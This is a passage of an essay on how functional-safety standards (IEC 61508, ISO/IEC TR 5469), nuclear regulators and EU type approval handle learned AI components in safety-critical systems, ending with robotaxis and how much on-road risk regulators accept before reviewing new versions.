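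A learned component fits neither half well. Its weights don't wear out, but it gives wrong answers at a rate that engineers can estimate only by testing. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. The entry concerns one software technique, and a developer may still use it by giving reasons that the assessor accepts, although people sometimes describe the entry as a ban on AI.

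In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess the first class with existing safety standards. They need additional methods for the second, and no adequate set of methods exists for the third. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that engineers use only during development, where a person can check the output. A network that suggests fault trees to an engineer therefore needs much less evidence than one that decides when to shut down a reactor. The report contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been writing a specification, TS 22440, that will contain them.

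Nuclear regulators have been similarly cautious. In 2024 the British, Canadian and US regulators published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications, which sets no new requirements and bans nothing outright. Its main considerations are how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much the AI can do without a person. By that reasoning, a network that helps staff schedule maintenance needs modest evidence, while one that controls reactor cooling would need a very strong case. A plant operator can reduce the evidence needed by keeping the shutdown system conventional and separate, so that a mistake by the network can't disable it. The nuclear industry has decades of experience with that arrangement.

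### The public as test subjects

Cars are different because other people share the road with them from the first day of service. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that EU Regulation 2022/1426 has turned this into an experiment on the public. A driverless car's behaviour depends partly on its interactions with an open environment, so no laboratory can inspect it fully. Regulators responded by limiting where the cars may drive, testing the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of examining its internal mechanisms, and moving much of the assessment onto public roads after approval. Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the cars are on sale.

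No developer can drive a self-driving car far enough before release to show that its death rate is as low as that of human-driven cars. Examining the car's components instead would not solve the problem, because nobody can yet prove that a network recognises every pedestrian.

Regulators defend the approach on other grounds. UNECE says common rules will prevent "fragmented national approaches", and it aims to build trust through rigorous standards that focus on outcomes, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Rules about outcomes can stay in place as technology changes, and they hold the manufacturer responsible for hazards that officials didn't think to test. If a service injures far fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo's has so far, each year of delay also means injuries that it could have prevented.

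This defence depends on authorities monitoring the outcomes. Avenoso (2026) argues in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that Europe's safety monitoring has not kept up even with cars that a driver supervises. Americans also seem to want more oversight. In a January 2026 survey for Consumer Reports, 89 per cent said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

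Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but the pedestrians around it don't choose to share the risk, however well it has been tested in simulation. A regulator can limit that risk by setting a distance after which each new version must pass a review. Suppose the first review comes after 14 million miles. By then, a version as safe as an average human driver would have had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, and a version ten times worse would have had about 30. An earlier review would reduce the possible harm but provide less evidence. Regulators already make this trade-off when they approve a car, and they could publish the number of serious crashes they have accepted.
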